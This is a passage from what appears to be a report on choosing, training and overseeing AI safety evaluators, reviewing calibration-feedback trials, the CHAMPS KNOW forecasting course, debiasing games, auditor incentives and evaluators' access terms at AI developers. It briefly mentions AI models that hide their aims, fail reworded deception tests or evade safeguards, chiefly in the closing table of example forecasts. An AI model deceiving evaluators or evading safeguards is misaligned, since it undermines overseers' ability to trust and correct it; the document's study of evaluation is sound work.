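Sets of related questions are even noisier, as they are in a track record. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. They conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

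### Trials of feedback

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the best-known training experiments. In the first, people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, an experimenter spent five to ten minutes going through a graph of their calibration with them. They improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training, so an employer might test people first and train only those who need it.

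Feedback has worked less well for interval estimates. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard MBA students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer. The answer fell outside the range 41% of the time before feedback and 23% afterwards, compared with the 2% expected from well-calibrated ranges.

Later researchers distinguished three kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives people the right answers. Performance feedback describes the pattern in their judgements, for example that they are right 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Environmental feedback is information about the subject itself.

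Outcome feedback has mixed effects. In one experiment, people who learned how badly they had done on five questions that were harder than they looked became slightly underconfident on the next 30. In another, people who got outcome feedback on a vocabulary test became more overconfident. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, suggest that outcome feedback helps only when it shows people how well they are doing. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* reports that people learned about their bias from the first feedback and gained nothing from more of it. In one of its experiments, the feedback also made forecasts more erratic, which cancelled out the benefit.

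Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared outcome feedback with several kinds of performance feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions. Calibration feedback improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence. Neither calibration feedback nor feedback about discrimination improved discrimination.

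In a randomised trial, Stone and Opel showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks, half hard to date and half easy, and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of individual advice. Another heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and the control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The table shows each group's results on both sets of slides. Overconfidence is in percentage points, negative figures mean underconfidence, and higher discrimination scores are better.

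| | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides by about six points more than no training did. On the easy slides, its advantage over no training could have been due to chance. People who received the feedback mostly stopped using 0% and 100% and gave probabilities between 30% and 70%, but they became no better at telling the periods apart.

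The lecture did improve discrimination on the hard slides, and it was the only training that improved the Brier score there by clearly more than no training did. But it made people more overconfident on the easy slides, because they overestimated how much they had learned. An evaluator who has just taken a course on how developers test AI models could easily make the same mistake, so employers who offer such a course should also teach calibration.

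### Lower confidence or better judgement

Kelly and Mandel's study raises the most serious doubt about calibration training. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took the three-to-four-hour online Hubbard course. Before and after the course, they answered 20 true-or-false questions and 20 interval questions about the populations of large cities. Kelly and Mandel matched the two tests for difficulty or familiarity but had no control group.

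Overconfidence, averaged over interval and true-or-false questions, fell from 21 points to 1. The final average is close to zero because two opposite errors cancel. The analysts' intervals were much too narrow before the course and improved a lot, but the published figures imply that their 90% intervals still contained the right answer no more than about 76% of the time afterwards. Their true-or-false answers were underconfident before the course and more so after it.

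The analysts' share of correct true-or-false answers also fell, from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four points. Analysts who improved on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general, without making them better at judging when they were right.

The course materials may have encouraged this. Trainees heard several times that most people are overconfident, and the tables for interpreting scores had two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. The process includes a premortem, in which people consider why they might be wrong, but no step for considering why they might be right.

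A general drop in confidence can look like learning, depending on the questions. Suppose an evaluator gets 60% of hard questions and 85% of easy ones right. The table shows her average confidence before training, after a ten-point drop on every question, and after real learning.

| | Confidence on hard questions (60% right) | Confidence on easy questions (85% right) | Sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
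| Before training | 75% | 82% | 0.28 |
| After a general drop | 65% | 72% | 0.28 |
| After real learning | 63% | 83% | 0.80 |

On a test with only hard questions, the general drop cuts her overconfidence from 15 points to 5, which looks like a success. On a test with only easy questions, it takes her from 3 points underconfident to 13. The sensitivity ratio tells the difference:

Sensitivity ratio = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard questions) ÷ (share right on easy questions − share right on hard questions)

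A ratio of 1 means that confidence rises and falls as much as accuracy does. The drop leaves the ratio at 0.28 (7 ÷ 25), and real learning raises it to 0.80 (20 ÷ 25). A trainer using this test has to decide which questions are hard without looking at the trainees' answers. Otherwise, questions that people got wrong by bad luck will end up in the hard group and exaggerate the pattern.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) used this measure to compare 15 people from their training experiments, tested three to twelve months after the training, with 12 untrained people and eight researchers who had studied overconfidence, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions about populations, distances and dates. A population question, for example, was hard if the two places had similar populations.

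| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 6 | −3 | −7 |
| Sensitivity ratio | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the best calibration score, but it was no more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained group. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledged that the trained people may have been lucky to get a test about as hard as the ones they had practised on. They estimated that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where it got 63% right, and the untrained group on one where it got 78% right.

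The researchers were more sensitive to difficulty than either group, but all eight were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought the researchers had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so the researchers may have been more sensitive for other reasons. Still, evaluators who have read about overconfidence may also overcorrect, and a course that lowers their confidence further would do harm.

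Intelligence analysts were already prone to underconfidence. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis that found it across more than 2,000 Canadian intelligence forecasts, and related work suggesting it was worst where analysts were most likely to face blame. Evaluators also work under the threat of blame. Lower confidence would make them less sure that a dangerous model is dangerous, as well as less sure that a safe one is safe, so it is not always the cautious choice.

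### Practice without a trainer

Individual feedback from a trainer takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) introduced the Practical scoring rule, which gives people points after each answer. Greenberg designed it to be easy to understand, adapting the logarithmic rule, which bases the score on the logarithm of the probability a person gave to the correct answer.

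Scoring answers with a logarithmic rule could teach calibration. Under one such rule, a right answer earns log₂(2p) points and a wrong one earns log₂(2(1 − p)), where p is the stated confidence. An answer given at 50% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 0.85 points and a wrong one loses 2.32. Someone who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time loses about 0.10 points per question on average, and would gain 0.12 by saying 70%.

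*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested the rule in two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group received no feedback. A second group learned whether each answer was right and, after each block of questions, what percentage they had got right. A third group got the same feedback, plus their Practical score for each answer and their overall over- or underconfidence after each block. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

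The samples were much larger than in any of the earlier experiments, and there was a control group, so the result deserves a lot of weight for this type of training. It may not apply to longer sessions with a trainer, which Martin and Mandel say have reduced bias in the past. The result could also depend on the task. The Canadian analysts were underconfident on similar true-or-false questions about cities, so Martin and Mandel's participants may have had little overconfidence to reduce.

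People with higher AOT scores were better calibrated in these experiments but did not improve more than others. The questionnaire may therefore help identify people who are already well calibrated, but not those who would benefit from training.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) reports a more favourable result. In this exploratory study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training with an app modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores, if the training was challenging enough. The researchers used statistical matching to compare trained students with similar untrained ones, which can't rule out unmeasured differences between the groups.

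### The strong claims

Douglas Hubbard, who founded the company that sells the course, has reported much better results than any of these trials produced. In a 2016 book, he and Richard Seiersen wrote that the company had trained well over 1,000 people in half-day workshops since 2001. They reported that by the fifth exercise, 80% of participants were ideally calibrated, another 10% had improved, and 10% had not improved.

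These figures are for trivia questions, and there was no control group. Hubbard's definition of "calibrated" allows for bad luck in the test, but this also lets some people pass who are still overconfident. With 20 interval questions and a pass mark of 17, for example, someone whose 90% intervals contain the answer 80% of the time would pass about 41% of the time. Kelly and Mandel's results from a version of the same training show what such a test can miss.

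Hubbard also describes a test on real predictions. In January 1997, 16 analysts he had trained at Giga Information Group, a technology research firm, gave a probability for each of 20 industry events happening by June. Their calibration was close to ideal, while 16 untrained clients of the firm were very overconfident. However, the training was not randomly assigned, and the analysts studied the industry for a living, so they might have done better than the clients without it. All 32 people also judged the same 20 events, so a few surprises could have changed the result.

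Shell's geologists are another popular example. Before training, when they gave a 40% chance of oil, they found it less than 20% of the time. The company gave them files on past sites with the results removed, asked for probabilities and ranges, and then told them what the drilling had found. Afterwards, when they gave a 30% chance of oil, they found it about three times in ten. Unlike most of the trials, this is evidence about real work, but there was no untrained comparison group, so better geological data could have contributed to the improvement.

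Weather forecasters have the best record of any profession. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1981 review, describes them as "quite well calibrated" after several years of experience, according to its abstract as reproduced on the blog Daily Speculations (2023). Kelly and Mandel add racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who also get quick feedback. None of this evidence comes from a trial of training. Weather forecasters answer the same kind of question every day, learn the result within a day or so, and have good weather models and plenty of data. An evaluator judging whether an AI model is hiding its aims has none of these advantages.

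### Carry-over to AI safety work

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that their training carried over modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others. Kelly and Mandel found no link between gains on two kinds of question, though both were about the same cities and asked on the same day. The football study is more encouraging because the students trained on general material and then forecast sports. An employer should expect trivia practice to reduce how often evaluators say they are 100% sure, and should not rely on it for much else.

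The gains may last for months. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained group was still not overconfident after three to twelve months, although only 16 of the 24 people agreed to be retested. Kelly and Mandel's analysts typically took the second test a day after the course, so their study doesn't show whether even the improvement in intervals would last.

Shell's method is probably the best model for evaluators, because the geologists practised on cases from their own job. An employer could build practice sets from past evaluations, as with the hiring test, using questions like "Did a second team get a similar score?" or "What share of attempts got past this safeguard?" The sets should include easy and hard questions in both formats, but nothing from the hiring test, which the evaluators have already seen.

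A single team is too small to show whether the training worked. Suppose ten evaluators answer 20 questions before training and 20 after, getting about 75% right. Chance could change their average overconfidence by up to about 8 points in either direction, more than the six-point gain in Stone and Opel's trial. With 100 questions each time and ten untrained evaluators for comparison, chance variation would fall to about 5 points, just small enough to detect a six-point gain.

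## Courses in probabilistic reasoning and open-minded thinking

Courses in probabilistic reasoning teach people how to arrive at a probability, whereas feedback drills show them how far their confidence is from their accuracy. The most thoroughly tested course is a short one that the Good Judgment Project wrote for its forecasters. It made their forecasts modestly more accurate, but there is much less evidence that any course makes people more open-minded or leads them to enjoy thinking more.

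### What CHAMPS KNOW contains

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the course changed over the project's four years. In the first year, one version taught probability, including averaging, historical trends and common biases, while another taught forecasters to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as intelligence agencies already trained their analysts. The project merged the two in the second year. In the third, it added advice on politics and named the result CHAMPS KNOW, with one letter for each principle. The course took at most about an hour and included short quizzes.

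The last column of the table adapts each principle, which the project wrote for political questions, to an evaluator's work.

| Letter | Principle | What an evaluator might do |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Ask how often similar claims about earlier models held up |
| H | Hunt for the right information | Read the test logs as well as the summary |
| A | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate | Revise an estimate after a new incident report |
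| M | Mathematical and statistical models | Extend the trend in benchmark scores |
| P | Post-mortem analysis | Work out why a past forecast was wrong |
| S | Select the right questions (year 3) or the right level of effort for each (year 4) | Spend less time on questions that more work won't settle |
| K | Know the power players and their preferences | Find out who decides whether to release the model |
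| N | Norms and protocols of institutions | Check what the developer's safety policy requires |
| O | Other perspectives should inform forecasts | Ask someone who disagrees |
| W | Wildcards, accidents and black swans | Leave some probability for events nobody has thought of |

A comparison class is a group of similar past cases, and the base rate is how often the event happened among them. Chang and colleagues give the example of US intelligence analysts before the invasion of Iraq, who judged it highly probable that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction but never mentioned a base rate in their assessments. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons and about 13% had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Among Middle Eastern countries the figure was about 17%. These are starting points, and Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s was a good reason to raise the estimate.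 But an analyst who starts at 17% has to explain which evidence justifies "highly probable".

### One safety test, step by step

In this invented example, a developer reports that its new model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outside team is about to repeat the test. Hana, an evaluator, has to forecast whether the team's score will be at least ten percentage points higher.

1. **Comparison class and base rate.** Hana finds 20 earlier cases in which outsiders repeated a developer's test. In five of them the score rose by at least ten points, so the base rate is 25%.
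2. **Update.** The developer gave the model only one attempt at each task. Hana guesses that this was true of 60% of the cases with a big rise and 20% of the others. In 100 cases, there would be 25 big rises, 15 of them with this weakness, and 75 other results, also 15 of them with the weakness. Half of the 30 cases with the weakness would be big rises, so her estimate goes up to 50%.
3. **Average.** Two colleagues who haven't seen Hana's estimate say 40% and 30%. The average of the three is 40%.

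The second step depends heavily on a guess. If Hana had thought that 40% of the other cases had the weakness, her estimate would have been 33%. She also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If she had put only single-attempt tests in her comparison class, the base rate would already account for the weakness and she shouldn't update on it again. Averaging helps less if the colleagues share her assumptions about outside testing.

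Counting cases out of 100 makes the second step easier to follow. Chang and colleagues cite several studies in which people reasoned better with frequencies than with percentages, but they did not test this in the tournament.

### Four years of randomised trials

The project randomly assigned forecasters to take the course or not, so the two groups should have been alike at the start. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. Trained forecasters took a course of about 45 minutes at the start of the season and could review it later. The control group answered the same questions and saw the same kind of feedback on their accuracy, but took no course.

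Chang and colleagues analysed all four years, counting only forecasters who had attempted more than 30 questions in the year.

| | Forecasters without / with the course | Brier score without | Brier score with | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability course | 152 / 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 1, scenario course | 152 / 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Year 2 | 194 / 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
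| Year 3 | 116 / 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 131 / 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise the gain from training as 6 to 11%, although their figure for the second year is 12%. After adjustment for question difficulty, a trained forecaster would beat an untrained one in about 58 to 66 of 100 random pairs, depending on the year. This difference is larger than those found with most questionnaires or reasoning tests in the same tournament, and the training took less than an hour per person.

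Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and discrimination in each of the first two years, whereas the feedback drills had mostly failed to improve discrimination. Untrained forecasters were more overconfident than trained ones. Forecasters were often too certain early in a question's life. When forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of that period, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

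Four features of the trials should temper an employer's expectations.

A control group that took no course is a weak comparison, because people who know they have had special training may try harder or take more pride in their forecasts, whatever the course contains. A better control group would have taken an equally long course on something else, as Stone and Opel's control group did in the art experiment.

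Counting only people with more than 30 questions could also bias the results. In the first year, trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones. If the course caused some weaker or busier people to fall below the threshold, the trained group would look better than it was. This can't explain the whole effect, because Mellers and colleagues found a clear first-year benefit in an analysis that included nearly everyone who had started.

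Training improved newcomers' accuracy less reliably than veterans'. Trained newcomers were 10% more accurate than untrained newcomers in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth. None of these differences was statistically significant by itself, though three such results in the same direction would be unlikely by chance. Trained veterans, who had already spent a season in the trained group, were 13% more accurate than untrained veterans in the second year and 9% in the third. A season of experience without the course produced no improvement. A new evaluator who takes the course once is more like the newcomers than the veterans.

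People who work in teams may gain less from training. In the second year, untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else. Among forecasters in teams, trained people did slightly worse than untrained people in a question's first week (0.40 against 0.38), better in the middle (0.28 against 0.32) and equally well in the last week (both 0.16). Evaluators usually discuss their judgements with colleagues, so an employer should probably expect a gain nearer the lower end of the range.

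Base rates can also mislead when something unusual happens. In one question, forecasters estimated the probability that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at the base rate of about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Starting from a base rate still works better over many questions, but an evaluator's most important question may be about a rare event.

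### Late starts and extra effort

Schuler and colleagues, whose reanalysis found no benefit from training under scores that account for timing, suggest that trained people started forecasting later.

The timing data from the original trials don't fit this explanation well. Among people who worked alone, trained forecasters were already more accurate in a question's first week, with Brier scores of 0.40 against 0.44 in the first year and 0.42 against 0.46 in the second. The advantage remained when Mellers and colleagues controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and how often they updated.

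A rough calculation also supports this. In the first year, the average score of untrained people working alone improved from 0.44 in the first week to 0.31 in the last. If the improvement was steady, skipping the first part of a question would improve someone's average by 0.065 times the share skipped. To produce the whole first-year gain of 0.04 this way, trained people would have had to start later than untrained people by about 60% of the question's life, or two months for a question open for the average 102 days. An hour of training is unlikely to cause that delay.

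The reanalysis is also weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears. Schuler and colleagues tested 29 variables, so they used 99.92% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95% to avoid false alarms, and a small real benefit could easily fail such a strict test. Still, their data included far more forecasters, and even the plain Brier score showed only a small benefit, so the true gain may well be smaller than 10%.

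Trained forecasters may also have done better because they put in more effort. A comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?* argues that unlimited updating plausibly favours people who are willing to spend more time, and asks for scores based only on each person's first answer. Trained forecasters did update more often in every year. In the third year they made 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 in the control group, but their gain was smallest that year, so the extra updates didn't bring a proportional improvement. Chang and colleagues estimate that more frequent forecasting accounted for roughly a fifth of the benefit in the first and third years, and found no significant effect in the other two. In the fourth year, the only one for which they report hours, trained people spent slightly less time on the tournament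 than the control group (3.7 hours a week against 4.1).

The difference between these analyses matters less for an employer than for a tournament. Evaluators usually have to judge a claim by a set date, so they can't improve their scores by waiting. The first-week results suggest that the course would improve their judgement on that date. It is worth an hour of every evaluator's time, but a 5% to 10% improvement is too small to make a poor judge into a good one, so the course can't replace careful selection.

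As with feedback drills, one team is too small to confirm the benefit. An employer would need about 75 trained and 75 untrained people, each with dozens of scored forecasts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the first year's.

### Which parts of the course work

The trials show only that the CHAMPS KNOW package helped as a whole, because nobody randomly assigned forecasters to learn one principle without the others. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in each written explanation. The table shows the average Brier scores of the forecasts with some of these explanations.

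| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Select the right level of effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| Any principle | 4,627 | 0.42 |
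| None (trained forecasters) | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| None (control group, which had no boxes) | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Forecasts explained with comparison classes had by far the best scores, but fewer than one explanation in ten used them. The political principles as a group were not linked to accuracy. Overall, forecasts were slightly worse when their explanations claimed a principle than when they claimed none.

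These comparisons are weak evidence about cause. People may use comparison classes mostly on easier questions with obvious precedents, and they write post-mortems mostly after making a wrong forecast. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that the other principles are useless, and say that researchers still need to test each one separately.

In November 2025, as part of a study of the effects of different forecasting training modules, Barker, Karger and colleagues asked people to predict how much the modules would improve accuracy (*Forecasting Training Survey*, 2025). Until results from such studies are available, an employer with only 20 minutes for training should teach comparison classes. The trainer should replace the political examples with cases from AI testing, and the advice on power players and institutions is probably the first thing to cut.

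In the first year, the scenario course helped people with lower scores on reasoning tests slightly more than high scorers, and in later years Chang and colleagues found no significant difference. So there is no reason to reserve the course for the strongest recruits.

### People who choose to be trained

Many organisations make training optional and then compare the people who took it with those who didn't. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a 2019 study by Joseph and Atanasov, which used data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Forecasters who chose to complete an optional course were 0.42 standard deviations more accurate than those who did not. If one forecaster were picked at random from each group, the trained one would be more accurate about 62% of the time.

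Self-selection may explain some of the difference, because people who finish an optional course are probably keener and more careful than those who skip it, and they might have forecast better without any training. Joseph and Atanasov argued from further analyses and experimental data that the training itself caused most of the difference. The randomised trials found an effect of similar size, which gives their argument some support, but the forecasters and questions were different, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

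Comparing people's forecasts before and after training doesn't solve the problem. Good Judgment (2023), the company that grew out of the project, advertises its two-day workshops with the results of people who used its public forecasting site before and after attending. Their forecasts were 8% worse than the crowd's before the workshop and 9% better afterwards. But people may sign up after a run of bad forecasts and then improve because their luck changes. Those who keep forecasting afterwards may be the ones who found they were good at it. The group also made more than four times as many forecasts after the workshop, so practice could have contributed, and the mix of questions was different. An employer who wants a fair comparison can randomly choose half the staff to train now and train the other half in six months.

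### Games and videos against bias

Forecasting courses aim to improve accuracy in general, while other training targets particular biases. IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournaments, also funded computer games to reduce such biases in intelligence analysts. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which participants either played one of these games or watched an instructional video, in a single session. One experiment covered biases including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The other covered biases including anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears.

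The games reduced people's scores on tests of each bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both times. The games probably did better because players practised and got personal feedback. Chang and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier research that only telling people about biases is the cheapest and least effective method, and that showing them how to check their reasoning works better.

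It is easier to avoid a bias in a test that obviously asks about it. To try to avoid this problem, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, did not tell students that the test was related to their training. The 290 graduate students received the training and solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Some happened to be scheduled for the training before the case and others after it. Those trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, the one that matched the evidence they had seen first.

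This is better evidence than a bias test, and the case resembles an evaluator's decision about releasing a model. But there was only one case, and the cautious choice was right, so training that made people more hesitant in general would have produced the same result. This was also the main doubt about calibration training. The students' timetables determined who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways. An employer who uses such a game should test it on one case where the right choice is to go ahead and another where it is to hold back.

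### Whether training changes the traits

None of these results shows that people became more open-minded. Chang and colleagues measured actively open-minded thinking (AOT) before assigning people to groups and report no later measurement. They also found that AOT hardly predicted accuracy in any of the four years, so forecasters could improve substantially without any change in the trait.

Courses in critical thinking are the nearest thing to training in open-mindedness. *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions* (Abrami et al., 2008) combined 117 studies with about 20,700 participants. Teaching raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation on average, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 63rd, though results varied widely between studies. Courses that taught the principles of good reasoning explicitly raised scores much more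 than those that left students to pick them up from the subject matter. This favours teaching evaluators principles such as using base rates by name, then having them practise them on real safety reports.

University seems to have a larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) estimates that students' critical thinking improves by roughly 0.6 standard deviations over a degree, and that the attitudes that go with it improve too. Some of the gain could have happened without any teaching, because students also grow older and those who dislike thinking hard may drop out. The same doubts would apply to a rise in need for cognition during university. Such a rise would also take years, so an employer can't expect a short course to match it.

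There is better evidence that statistics courses change how people reason. Chang and colleagues cite several studies in which students who took statistics got better at everyday problems involving chance, though few of these studies assigned students at random. In one of them, students with higher admission test scores improved only slightly more than others (r = 0.16), which suggests that people across a range of ability can learn the skill.

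An instruction can change how people treat evidence without changing their character. In a 1984 experiment, Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to read studies on both sides. Asking them to be fair and unbiased made little difference. Asking them to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite greatly reduced their bias. An evaluator reading a safety report can similarly ask whether they would accept a test if the model had failed it.

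The instruction works while people are following it, so it may be better placed on the form where evaluators write up their conclusions than in a one-off course. The form could require evaluators to give the strongest argument against their conclusion and to state what they would have said about the same method if the result had been different. It should also ask for the best reason the conclusion might be right, which the Hubbard course left out.

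A higher questionnaire score after training is poor evidence that any of this has happened. A course on open-minded thinking teaches that good thinkers revise their opinions, and the AOT scale then measures agreement with the same idea. Someone can learn the approved answer in an afternoon and go on reading evidence as before. A rise in the score is even less informative because Stanovich and Toplak found that high scorers are no less prone to myside bias.

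An employer could test whether a course changes behaviour by writing two versions of a short safety report, with identical methods and opposite results. Half the evaluators would rate the quality of the method in one version and half in the other, with different evaluators doing this before and after the course. Before training, evaluators who worry about AI might give the method 3.9 out of 5 when the model fails the test and 3.3 when it passes. If the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2 among trained people and stays the same among untrained people, the course has changed how they judge evidence. If only the trained people's scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) rise, the course has probably changed how they describe themselves.

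## Evaluators in post: monitoring, incentives and AI assistance

Even well-selected and well-trained evaluators may write dishonest or careless reports, because they may depend on the company whose evidence they are judging. Financial auditors have the same problem. They judge whether a company's records support its claims, and that company usually chooses and pays them. Researchers have studied auditors for decades, which makes them the closest tested parallel to AI safety evaluators.

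### Sceptical people and sceptical judgements

Auditing standards call for "professional scepticism", meaning a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. *Development of a Scale to Measure Professional Skepticism* (Hurtt, 2010) measures it with 30 statements, each rated from 1 to 6, for a total of 30 to 180. The statements cover six traits. Three concern evidence: a questioning mind, a willingness to suspend judgement and a wish to know more. The fourth, interpersonal understanding, is a grasp of why people act as they do, including why they might mislead an auditor. The last two, autonomy and self-esteem, matter because an auditor who notices a problem still has to raise it with someone who won't want to hear it. The AOT scale overlaps with the traits about evidence but has no equivalent of autonomy or self-esteem.

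Hurtt, Eining and Plumlee (2008) found that people who scored high on Hurtt's scepticism scale noticed more contradictions in a set of audit papers and thought of more alternative explanations. Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, gave 96 Dutch auditors both Hurtt's scale and a measure of how little they trusted other people. Distrust was more closely linked to sceptical judgements than scores on Hurtt's scale were, especially when the client's internal controls were weak.

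Sceptical judgements aren't always correct, though. As with the ratings of bad arguments, someone who doubted everything would score well in a study that counted only doubts.

Pressure from clients also affects how much evidence auditors collect. Bennett and Hatfield (2013) found that junior auditors asked for less evidence when they had to get it from a client manager who was older and knew more about accounting. An evaluator questioning a developer's senior engineers is in a similar position. Pressure can also come from the auditor's own firm. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found that supervisors marked down auditors who had followed up a reasonable suspicion and found nothing wrong. Auditors who are treated this way learn not to follow up their suspicions.

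### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the auditors' terms instead of choosing different auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For two years, the researchers and the state regulator put about half of 473 plants under a different system:

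1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements at the same plants.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Nobody had tested the auditors for honesty or scepticism. The improvement also appeared within audit firms that worked under both systems.

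The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is easy to check, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney. A second team can repeat a test of an AI model's hacking skill in much the same way, but it can't check a judgement that the model has no hidden aims like this. The regulator could also impose the new system on the plants, whereas AI developers mostly agree their own terms with outside evaluators.

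### Terms inside AI companies

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

In autumn 2026, two developers let evaluators work on their premises. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's prior approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish freely, while those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

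OpenAI agreed separate terms with each of its four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes parts of all four. The last column of the table lists a forecast that each team could record before it knew the answer.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication | A forecast that could be scored |
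|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company laptops, office space and tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data, and METR can say so | Will a search of internal records find an incident that Anthropic's report left out? |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports. OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | What share of planted attempts to evade safeguards will OpenAI detect? |
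| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays | In what share of a random sample of transcripts will reviewers find misbehaviour? |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Will a model that passes a test for deception fail a reworded version? |
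| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems, not further defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published | Will a given change to training reduce an unwanted behaviour? |

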